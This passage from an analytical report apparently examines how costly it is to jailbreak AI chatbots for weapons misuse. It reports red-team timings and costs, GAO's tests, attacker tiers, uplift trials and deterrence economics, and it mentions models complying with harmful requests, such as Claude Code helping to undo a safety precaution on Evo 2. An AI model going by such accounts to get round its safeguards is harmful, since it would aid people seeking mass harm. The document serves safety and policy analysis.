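GAO's figure of under 12 hours is an upper bound and the Institute's figure of over 7 hours is a lower bound, so we can't tell from them whether GAO faced tougher safeguards. GAO's time also included asking the questions needed to build a plan, so the investigators may have broken the safeguards in the first hour and spent the rest on details.

They also needed much less from each chatbot than the Institute did. Planning one scenario takes a series of related answers, not a universal jailbreak, so an attacker with a single narrow aim can have a lower attack cost than tests of universal jailbreaks suggest.

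The subject matter probably helped as well. Developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on biological misuse, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI added protections to GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 after rating them "High" for biological and chemical risk. Information about explosives and electrical substations is easier to find elsewhere, and many questions about either have an innocent purpose. Davies's figure of 10 minutes for requests outside biology suggests that an expert would have needed far less than 12 hours for GAO's scenarios, though he doesn't say which requests he means.

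A single figure for a company is misleading because its models differ. GAO tested the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All were older than the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reports that when NBC News tested OpenAI's models in October 2025, GPT-5 refused in all 20 attempts, the smaller GPT-5-mini complied 49% of the time, and two open-weight models answered 97.2% of 250 harmful queries. ChatGPT sometimes switches to the smaller model when a user reaches a usage limit, so the same customer could get weaker safeguards later in the day.

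The 20 refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that complied with 14% of attempts would still refuse 20 in a row about 5% of the time. NBC News did not time its attempts, so the results don't show how long a determined attacker would need.

Skill is the hardest difference to adjust for. GAO says that the time to get results could vary with the user's experience, and it agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare chatbots. Its investigators acted as ordinary users, but Walsh directs the agency's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, and his staff may well have known more about computers than most people who would attempt such an attack.

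### An expert's hour and a novice's

The Institute doesn't say how much longer than its experts a novice would need to develop something like the 7-hour jailbreak. If he needed ten times as long, he would spend 70 hours, or about nine working days. If he needed a hundred times as long, he would spend 700 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work. Someone planning an attack over a year might accept nine days of work but give up at four months. Without an estimate of that multiple, a developer can't tell which amateurs a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours of expert time has deterred.

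The ratio of novice time to expert time probably also differs between the two systems. A novice could have read about the public weakness in the older system and might have exploited it in an evening. The newer system had no published weakness to copy, so novices might never have succeeded however long they tried. Needing a new jailbreak may therefore have multiplied the time novices required by much more than 40, for as long as nobody published one.

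A novice also has trouble knowing when to stop, because he may not recognise a working jailbreak. The Institute cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. He could test the answers in a laboratory, but that would take months and cost money.

By contrast, a trained biologist who has never attacked a model would recognise a good answer but might take weeks to obtain one, unless she bought a jailbreak or found one that someone had posted.

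## Who the misusers are and what they can spend

The better-protected system in the AI Security Institute's tests took over seven hours to jailbreak. That might stop a novice who doesn't know where to begin, but a state programme could assign one employee and have a jailbreak the next day.

### Two scales of attacker

At the low end, Clymer and colleagues consider a novice, defined as one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count only serious attempts, in which the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

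RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, built a longer scale for a different problem, which was what it would take to stop someone stealing a model's parameters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts cyber operations into five levels of "operational capacity", with the help of security experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the know-how behind AI models, reuses the five levels unchanged.

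Level 1 is an amateur with limited professional experience in information security, who has several days and up to $1,000. Level 2 is a capable professional who has several weeks, up to $10,000 and their own hacking tools. Level 3 is about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. This level covers many well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. RAND also includes insiders at this level, such as a senior researcher at the company, who have less money but already have access.

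The attackers at levels 4 and 5 are states. At level 4, 100 specialists work for a year with up to $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. At level 5, 1,000 people work for years with up to $1 billion. Only the most capable states attempt this, and only for their few highest priorities. The budget per person is $100,000 at both level 3 and level 4. At level 4, the state mainly adds people, time and advantages that money can't easily buy, such as legal cover and access to communication networks.

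At the low end of the two scales, Clymer's novice may have three times as much money as RAND's professional hacker, partly because RAND counts what an attacker spends on one operation and Clymer and colleagues count everything the novice has available. The hacker is still more dangerous to a computer network because he is more skilled.

RAND's levels describe the capacity to break into organisations, so applying them to jailbreaks is an inference. The inference is reasonable for money, people and time, but weaker for skill. RAND treats each level as including all the capacities of the levels below it, but this doesn't hold for skills in biology or chemistry. A ransomware gang could reach level 3 even if none of its members had worked in a laboratory.

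Criminal groups vary too much in size to fit one level. *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business*, by the security company TrendAI, sorts them by staff and revenue. A small group has one to five people and earns under $500,000 a year, a medium one has 6 to 49 people and earns up to $50 million, and a large one exceeds both figures. Most groups are small. RAND's level 3 budget of $1 million for a single operation is at least twice what a small group earns in a year, so the typical criminal group is probably closer to level 2.

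The table combines these sources. The two skill columns are rough judgements because none of the sources measures how well each kind of attacker breaks AI safeguards.

| Misuser | Money | People | Time | Skill in the harmful field | Skill at breaking safeguards | Source for resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Under $30,000 in total | 1 | Over two weeks | Little or none | Copies public jailbreaks | Clymer and colleagues |
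| Skilled individual | Up to $10,000 per operation | 1 | Several weeks | Strong in one field | Strong only if that field is computing | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, level 2 |
| Extremist group | Up to $1 million per operation, if well resourced | About 10 | Several months | Depends on whom it recruits | Depends on whom it recruits | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, level 3 |
| Criminal business | Under $500,000 a year if small, over $50 million if large | 1 to 5 if small, 50 or more if large | Weeks to months | Strong in hacking, rarely in biology | Often strong | TrendAI; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 2 and 3, for time |
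| State programme | $10 million to $1 billion per operation | 100 to 1,000 | A year or more | Experts in every field | Can employ a full-time team | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 4 and 5 |

Most of these budgets are far above the measured attack costs. FAR.AI's average costs per universal jailbreak, $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, are within even a level 1 amateur's $1,000 budget. If the average on the two stronger models were exactly FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200, then under the search model from the first section, a skilled individual who spent $10,000 would succeed about half the time, and a group that spent $1 million would almost certainly succeed. To limit the group's chance of success to 5%, the average cost would have to be about $20 million. For a state operation with $10 million, it would have to be about $200 million. The seven hours of expert work, worth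 $700 to $3,500 at the wages assumed earlier, would take one member of any team a day. At these prices, cost can hold back only individuals and the smallest groups, and lack of skill probably slows a novice more than cost does.

### Individuals

Clymer and colleagues' safety case covers only novices. It rests on the claim that the AI model adds risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm, so a developer who expects skilled people to benefit would need a different argument. The novices' resources determine how the developer tests and defends the model. The developer's red team must be more competent on average than individual novices, so that its results understate how long a novice would need. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. For example, it would buy a jailbreak priced at $5,000 but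 not one priced at $50,000, which is more than any novice in the safety case could spend.

A misuser's own skill can be a poor guide to what he can do with a model's help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in one month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. His skill puts him near the bottom of RAND's scale, but 17 break-ins in a month looks more like the work of a professional team. The table shows what misusers have before a model helps them. A developer who plans only for people already capable of serious harm will therefore miss some of the people a model makes capable of it.

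Skill in AI can also make up for a lack of skill in biology, at least in work done on a computer. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe a test on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic data. As a precaution, its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. One of the paper's three authors, an AI engineer with no background in biology, partly undid that precaution in a weekend for about $760, with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An expert had earlier taken several weeks to get a similar result, but did not have some training code that other researchers published afterwards.

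The altered model's gain on viruses it had not trained on was not statistically significant, and Righetti and colleagues consider the risk low because other public models already do better. But Claude Code did most of the difficult work without refusing, so the attack cost of its safeguards was zero for this task.

The best-known biological attack attributed to a skilled individual is the 2001 anthrax letters. They killed five people, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* calls them the deadliest use of a bioweapon in modern US history. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker relied on his training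 and his job, neither of which a novice could buy with $30,000.

Deadly biological attacks are rare, although many people have the training to attempt one. According to Transformer, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. If the average since the 2001 anthrax letters was 8,000 a year, about 200,000 people have qualified, and nobody in the country has carried out a deadlier biological attack in that time. This suggests that very few people with the skills want to use them this way. But an AI model could give the skills to people who want to cause mass harm and are held back by ignorance. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

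### Extremist groups and criminal businesses

Extremist groups have occasionally used biological and chemical weapons, with very uneven results. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how the Rajneeshee cult contaminated food at ten restaurants in Oregon in 1984, making about 750 people ill but killing nobody. The cult wanted to keep voters away from a local election, so it didn't need a lethal weapon.

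Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader prophesied an apocalypse, had larger aims and far more money. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and by most estimates hundreds of millions of dollars in wealth. By common estimates, it spent around $30 million on chemical weapons alone. In 1995 its members released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult also tried several times to spread biological agents in the early 1990s, apparently without killing anyone.

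Aum had about 30 times the level 3 budget and worked for years instead of months, yet its biological programme failed because the group lacked competence. Expert help from a model might matter most to this kind of group, which a price would deter least. A $14,200 jailbreak would have cost about one two-thousandth of what Aum reportedly spent on chemical weapons. The group's main obstacle would have been finding someone able and willing to supply the jailbreak without attracting the police.

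Criminal businesses mostly want money, so they are more likely to misuse a model for hacking and fraud than for mass killing. But they could help more dangerous people by selling them jailbreaks. A novice who buys a working jailbreak no longer needs the skill to find one, and the seller can recover even a high cost of finding it by selling to many customers.

### State programmes

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how much a state can put into such weapons. The programme, which CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, calls "shockingly large", employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. CNAS still thinks large-scale biological attacks by states are unlikely in the near term, because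 the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Having the resources is therefore a poor sign of intent for states, as it is for PhD biologists.

States are much more active in hacking. RAND's 2024 report collected some indications of how much they spend. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion to training. The FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Estimates of North Korea's yearly spending ranged from $400 million to $800 million, and even the lower figure would pay for 40 level 4 operations.

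A single attack also costs a state much less than these totals suggest, because the state can reuse its tools. RAND gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over the Chrome browser, which might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop. If a state uses the flaw against 50 targets, the average cost is $10,000 each, and adding another target costs almost nothing until someone fixes the flaw. A state agency can likewise spread the cost of a universal jailbreak across the many teams it serves.

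States nevertheless use commercial models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic said the model did most of the technical work and people stepped in for a few key decisions. The group evidently found a safeguarded commercial product worth using even though a state could have paid for its own tools, perhaps because getting past the safeguards cost so little. A higher attack cost might have led the group to use other tools, but it would hardly have exhausted a state's budget.

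There is much less evidence of state involvement in biological misuse. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic has described five attempts to get Claude's help enhancing pathogens or toxins, each by users who hid which country they were in. A state programme might hide its location, but so might a private user in a country where Claude is unavailable, so we can't tell from this alone which tier these users belonged to.

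### Whom developers plan to stop

The largest developers mostly design their safeguards against people with limited training. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. OpenAI's 2025 framework rated helping novices create known biological or chemical threats as "High" and helping experts develop highly dangerous new ones as "Critical". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework concerned actors with low to medium resources.

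OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, while Clymer and colleagues define one as someone with little or no relevant experience. A biology graduate would be a novice under OpenAI's definition but probably not under Clymer's. She would need much less help from a model than someone with little or no experience, and would be much better at spotting a wrong answer. Two developers could therefore both claim to have stopped novices while defending against people with quite different abilities.

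All three companies treat theft of a model's parameters separately, as a matter of computer security. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that security at the stricter tier was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could probably defend their technical secrets against level 3 attackers while working much as they do now, but might need government help against levels 4 and 5. If the same is true of jailbreaks, level 3 is roughly the most a developer could hope to resist alone.

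An article in Time argues that AI safety work focuses too heavily on one scenario, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and much less on every other. Some focus on amateurs is justified, because novices gain the most from expert advice and have the fewest other ways to get it. But this focus neglects organised groups, which can have both the motive for mass murder and the money to defeat safeguards that would be too expensive for one person to overcome. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) says that developers and government testing institutes now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern.

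### Blocking individuals and deterring states

In an August 2026 strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks, RAND argues that different attackers need different defences. A lone individual depends on information and materials that other people control, so cutting off either may stop him. A well-funded group or a state can get round such barriers or produce what it needs itself. The remaining option is to deter it by raising the costs it expects or the chance of getting caught.

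In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra argues for controlling materials on the grounds that a model's answers are only a small part of an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. A novice who defeats a model's safeguards could therefore still fail when he tries to order what he needs, though a state with its own laboratories would not have that problem.

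The strategy has nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one extends screening of biological materials and the customers who order them. Three more aim to deter attackers through early warning, tracing an attack to its source and rapid response to outbreaks. The last two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. A developer can provide safeguards and monitor its own users, but it can't threaten a state with retaliation or contain an outbreak.

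The argument is weakest for groups like Aum. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the RAND team sorted attackers into six profiles and found that some, such as ideologically driven non-state groups, are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. That fits a small cell that has to buy its materials, but a rich cult with its own scientists and buildings could get around many of the controls and might not fear punishment at all.

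For such groups, detection may matter more than price or punishment. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes how a group that tries several AI models and orders from several suppliers leaves traces that look harmless to each company. The pattern could become visible if the traces were collected centrally, which no single company or agency can do alone. A group that spends heavily on breaking safeguards may also leave more traces, so a higher attack cost could help expose attackers who can easily afford it.

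Much of this defence doesn't exist yet. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest measures would take more than four years to build. National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* concludes that the United States lacks a complete strategy for deterring biological weapons, so a developer that counts on deterrence to stop states has a weak defence. Guerra sees some time to prepare, and told Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that most dangerous thresholds in biological AI "have not yet been crossed".

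RAND's strategy also considers only events roughly ten or more times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. The anthrax letters and the Tokyo subway attack were far smaller. A safeguard that made no difference to the risk of a global pandemic could still prevent an attack that kills dozens or hundreds. Individuals and small groups have so far come much closer to attacks of that size than to causing a global pandemic.

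## What success is worth to an attacker

Even an attacker with plenty of money has no reason to pay $14,000 for a jailbreak that barely helps him. A jailbreak is worth Δp × V to him, where Δp is how much it raises his chance of success and V is the dollar value he puts on success. Several trials give a rough idea of Δp for novices. V is harder to estimate because it depends on the attacker's motive, but research on hijacking and fraud shows how people with different motives react when the crime gets harder.

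### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The participants worked without a teacher in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a jailbreak would provide.

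The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and the gap was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than doubling it.

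The trial was too small to settle the question because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since.

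Wrong advice from those models explains part of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting lab work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, but only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable combination and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may have been more capable. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, and they think a new trial could find more uplift.

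The trial also gives some support to people who doubt that inexperience in the lab offers much protection. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half the internet group managed it. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and other biosecurity scientists, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. But the very low completion rate for the whole sequence suggests that inexperience does offer protection. The trial's two results are consistent if beginners can learn most steps but rarely get through all of them.

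### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on eight sets of difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but their interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, and the share of right answers rose to about 3.4 times its original level. Novices with AI did better than experts using only the internet on three of the four problem sets that had scores for those experts.

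The exception among the eight sets was a long virology task in which the people without AI scored slightly higher, 58% to 53%. Both groups had received the scientific paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned the task from searching into reading. If so, part of the uplift in the other sets came from AI helping people find the right information, and an attacker who already had that information would gain less from a jailbreak.

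These participants used models with normal safeguards, and 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But they were answering test questions and had no reason to state a harmful purpose.

Planning an attack is a step between answering questions and working at a bench. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used an unreleased model and others had only a search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. They sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. The study came largely from Amazon researchers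 and covered one evaluation before release, so the result may not apply to stronger models from other companies.

Most of Gupta and colleagues' participants had taken at least one relevant college course. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the cell-growing task, but almost everyone in their trial was close to the bottom of the scale.

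The public evidence on newer models is mostly developers' own statements. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 "can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks", as quoted by the Hindustan Times. That claim is about the model working alone, and a novice using Fable 5 would probably get less out of it than the claim implies, because models working alone often outscored the novices using them in Zhang and colleagues' study. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist, considers the net effect of chatbots on current biological risk relatively limited, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which was reporting on a New York Times analysis.

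### From a ratio to a chance

The trials report a model's effect as a ratio, but the value of a jailbreak depends on how many percentage points it adds to the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a jailbroken model makes success 1.4 times as likely and the attacker values success at $10 million. If his chance without the model is 5%, it rises by 2 percentage points and the jailbreak is worth $200,000 to him. If his chance is 0.1%, it rises by 0.04 points and the jailbreak is worth only $4,000. The more competent attacker would be willing to pay fifty times as much for the same 1.4-fold increase.

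None of the trials establishes a realistic base rate. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and let them attempt the tasks separately, whereas a real attacker would have to find the equipment, obtain the materials and combine all the steps. The attacker's chance of success without AI is probably far below 6.6%. But if AI removed the one obstacle the attacker could not otherwise overcome, it might multiply that chance by much more than 1.4.

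How much an attacker will pay also depends on how much he thinks the model helps. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, participants using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Someone who has never used a model for laboratory work may therefore pay too much for a jailbreak, and someone who has may stop paying. Overconfidence also raises what attackers will pay. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with AI scored about 45% on answers they said they were 100% sure of.

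### Attackers who want money

Schechter and Smith compare likely loot with likely punishment, an approach they borrowed from Gary Becker. It applies to other criminals too, and *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) uses it to study hijackers.

Suppose a thief has an 80% chance of getting away with $50,000 and would count a conviction as a loss of $100,000. His expected gain is $40,000 and his expected loss is $20,000, so he goes ahead. If better policing cuts his chance of success to 60%, his expected gain falls to $30,000 and his expected loss rises to $40,000, so he doesn't. Doubling the punishment instead would only make the two equal, at $40,000 each. In this case a higher chance of capture deters him more than a harsher punishment, and a developer's safeguards also work mainly by lowering an attacker's chance of success.

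Many attacks that would work never happen because they would lose money. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) argue that most internet users come to no harm despite poor security because a criminal who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost more than those accounts would yield. For example, if each name cost 50 cents to learn and the names opened 100 accounts holding $1,000 each, the criminal would spend $500,000 to steal $100,000.

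A model that did the research for 5 cents a name would turn that loss into a profit of $50,000. If the criminal needed a jailbreak to get the model to do it, he would pay at most $50,000 for one, so a higher attack cost would prevent the fraud even if he had far more in the bank. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* notes that patterns of cybercrime stayed remarkably stable through the 2010s while the technology changed completely, which fits the idea that profit matters more than what is technically possible.

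This reasoning works well for fraud and ransomware but applies to little of the danger of mass killing, which rarely makes money. Extortion is the main exception. In 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper hijacked an American airliner, extorted $200,000 and escaped by parachute, and a wave of similar hijackings followed. Dugan and colleagues cite an estimate that each successful extortion hijacking in the United States prompted two more attempts on average. Publicity for one successful crime made others expect more from copying it. The first profitable extortion with an AI-designed weapon, even if it were a bluff, could similarly make a jailbreak worth more to many people at once.

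### Attackers who want the harm itself

An ideological attacker makes no money from an attack to weigh against its cost, but we can estimate the dollar value they place on success from what they would give up to make it more likely. If a group would spend its entire $1 million to raise its chance of success by 5 percentage points, it values success at $20 million or more. A group that would sacrifice its members' lives may value success so highly that the exact figure doesn't matter, and only its budget, its skill and how long it is willing to keep trying limit it.

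Attackers also differ in what they count as success. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers reached their destination and avoided immediate arrest or death. Dugan and colleagues point out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would be failures under this definition.

The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, whose members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and weapons engineering. The group evidently found the help worth the trouble of using five companies' products. The article does not say what the group spent on getting past the products' safeguards.

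Suppose someone offers a working jailbreak for $60,000 to two buyers, neither of whom has a cheaper way to get the same help. One is the fraudster with the dogs' names. The other is the committed group described above, which has a budget of $1 million and values a successful attack at $20 million. The group's chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack is 1% without the model and 1.4% with it.

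| | Fraudster | Committed group |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Result without the model | No profitable fraud | 1% chance of success |
| Result with the model | $50,000 profit | 1.4% chance of success |
| What the jailbreak is worth | $50,000 | 0.4% × $20 million = $80,000 |
| Buys at $60,000? | No | Yes |

Both attackers can afford the jailbreak, but only the group buys it. The price would have to exceed $80,000 to deter the group. If the group valued success at $500 million, the jailbreak would be worth $2 million to it, and only a price above its budget would deter it.

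The result depends on the details, however. A fraudster who could run the same fraud twice before the developer fixed the weakness would gain $100,000 and would buy the jailbreak. If the devoted group had only a 0.1% chance of success, the jailbreak would add just 0.04 percentage points, worth $8,000, and the group would not buy it. Price can therefore deter even a devoted group, provided that the model adds little to its chances. The danger grows quickly as models improve, because the value of a jailbreak rises in proportion to the uplift.

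Terrorists respond to obstacles more than their reputation suggests. Dugan and colleagues studied 826 hijacking attempts from 1947 to 1985. In early 1973 the United States installed metal detectors at airports, put police at the checkpoints and agreed with Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers. They estimate that the rate of non-terrorist attempts then fell by about 63% and the rate of terrorist attempts by about 47%. With only 123 terrorist cases, though, the true change in terrorist attempts could be anywhere from a 76% fall to a 17% rise.

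Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists. However, their test of whether the effect differed between the two groups gave only weak evidence that it did (z = 0.78, where about 2 is the usual threshold). The data are compatible with terrorists being much harder to deter, and with no difference at all.

### States, denial and punishment

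Theorists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes an attack less likely to work or more expensive to attempt, as a strong safeguard does. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm afterwards, such as a military response.

Defenses that make an attack likely to fail deter only people who know about them. Hijackings of flights from American airports did not fall when the authorities ordered tighter passenger screening in January 1972, but they fell by about 80% after the measures of early 1973, which included metal detectors and police. Dugan and colleagues think the metal detectors and police worked better because everyone could see them, though the measures came too close together to separate their effects. Jailbreaking also differs from hijacking in that someone who fails usually gets a refusal and can try again, while a hijacker who fails at the checkpoint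 goes to prison.

Punishment best deters people who plan to enjoy the result. When Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, hijackers could no longer expect to walk free in Havana, and the rate of hijackings to Cuba fell by about a third. Punishing terrorists and their sponsors has a poorer record. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, and found no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

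A state has more to lose than a terrorist cell and knows that its enemies can find it, so when it plans a biological attack, the threat of retaliation probably matters much more than the price of a jailbreak. If the state expects retaliation to cost it $10 billion, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that the victim identifies it adds $100 million to the attack's expected cost. That is 1,000 times what a $100,000 increase in the price of a jailbreak would add.

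Punishing an attacker depends on knowing who they are, so a state that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to hold back. An article from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, says that methods for tracing a biological attack have improved since the anthrax letters of 2001 but are still not fully ready for the next one, according to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire. The article also warns that AI could help design agents that escape existing methods. According to Enikos, some of the requests about pathogens that Anthropic received from abroad appear to have come from state laboratories. Such a laboratory might be doing ordinary research, defensive work or weapons development, and would value a model's help very differently in each case.

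### When higher costs move attackers elsewhere

Airport security looks like a clear success if one counts only hijackings. Dugan and colleagues cite William Landes's estimate that, without the screening introduced in 1973, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings by the end of 1976 than the 11 that took place.

Using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages. Stronger embassies led to fewer sieges and more assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports Enders's finding that other complicated attacks, such as kidnapping, replaced hijackings one for one. He and Sandler explain this by treating terrorists like firms, which switch to a substitute when one product becomes more expensive.

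Lum, Kennedy and Sherley's review of five studies supports this. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention methods, the review found that airport security prevented about 6 hijackings per period but led to about 6.8 more terrorist attacks of other kinds. The overall effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are closer to one well-studied case than to five separate ones.

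Ordinary crime is often different. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, draw on a long line of research to argue that displacement is "far from inevitable" and depends on the details of the crime. Protecting one target often reduces crime at unprotected targets nearby as well, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. The availability of substitutes helps explain the difference. A terrorist cell planning to take hostages at gunpoint can switch to kidnapping with much the same people and skills, while a hijacker who wants a free flight to Havana has few alternatives to a plane.

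When safeguards make an AI model harder to misuse, someone planning mass murder can get the same help elsewhere or choose another weapon. Safeguards can save many lives even if every attacker switches to a less deadly weapon. For example, if ten groups each have a 0.1% chance of releasing a pathogen that kills a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. If safeguards drive all ten to bombs, and each has an even chance of killing 20 people, the expected toll is 100. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 5, but expected deaths fall by 99%.

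Counting incidents can also overstate the benefit of protection. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when governments protected buildings, terrorists attacked people instead, which may have meant fewer incidents but more deaths. Few alternatives, however, could kill as many people as a pandemic. The hijacking evidence is therefore a poor guide to how many lives safeguards against biological misuse could save, but it is a good reason to expect that some of the people they stop will try something else.

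## From time spent on a jailbreak to expected harm

Economists could count hijackings before and after airports installed metal detectors, but a developer deciding whether to release an AI model has no comparable record, because as far as anyone knows nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with one. The developer may know only that its red team took, say, seven hours to find a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues propose a calculation, called an uplift model, that turns such times into expected harm per year. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which employs three of the six researchers, says in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the aim is to let developers set thresholds on the measured strength of safeguards for a given level of risk.

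### The inputs

The calculation covers one route to one kind of large-scale harm, and it needs seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt, such as deaths | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time attackers will invest before giving up | Experts on the threat |
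| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds after t weeks of work, with no AI model available | Experts on the threat |
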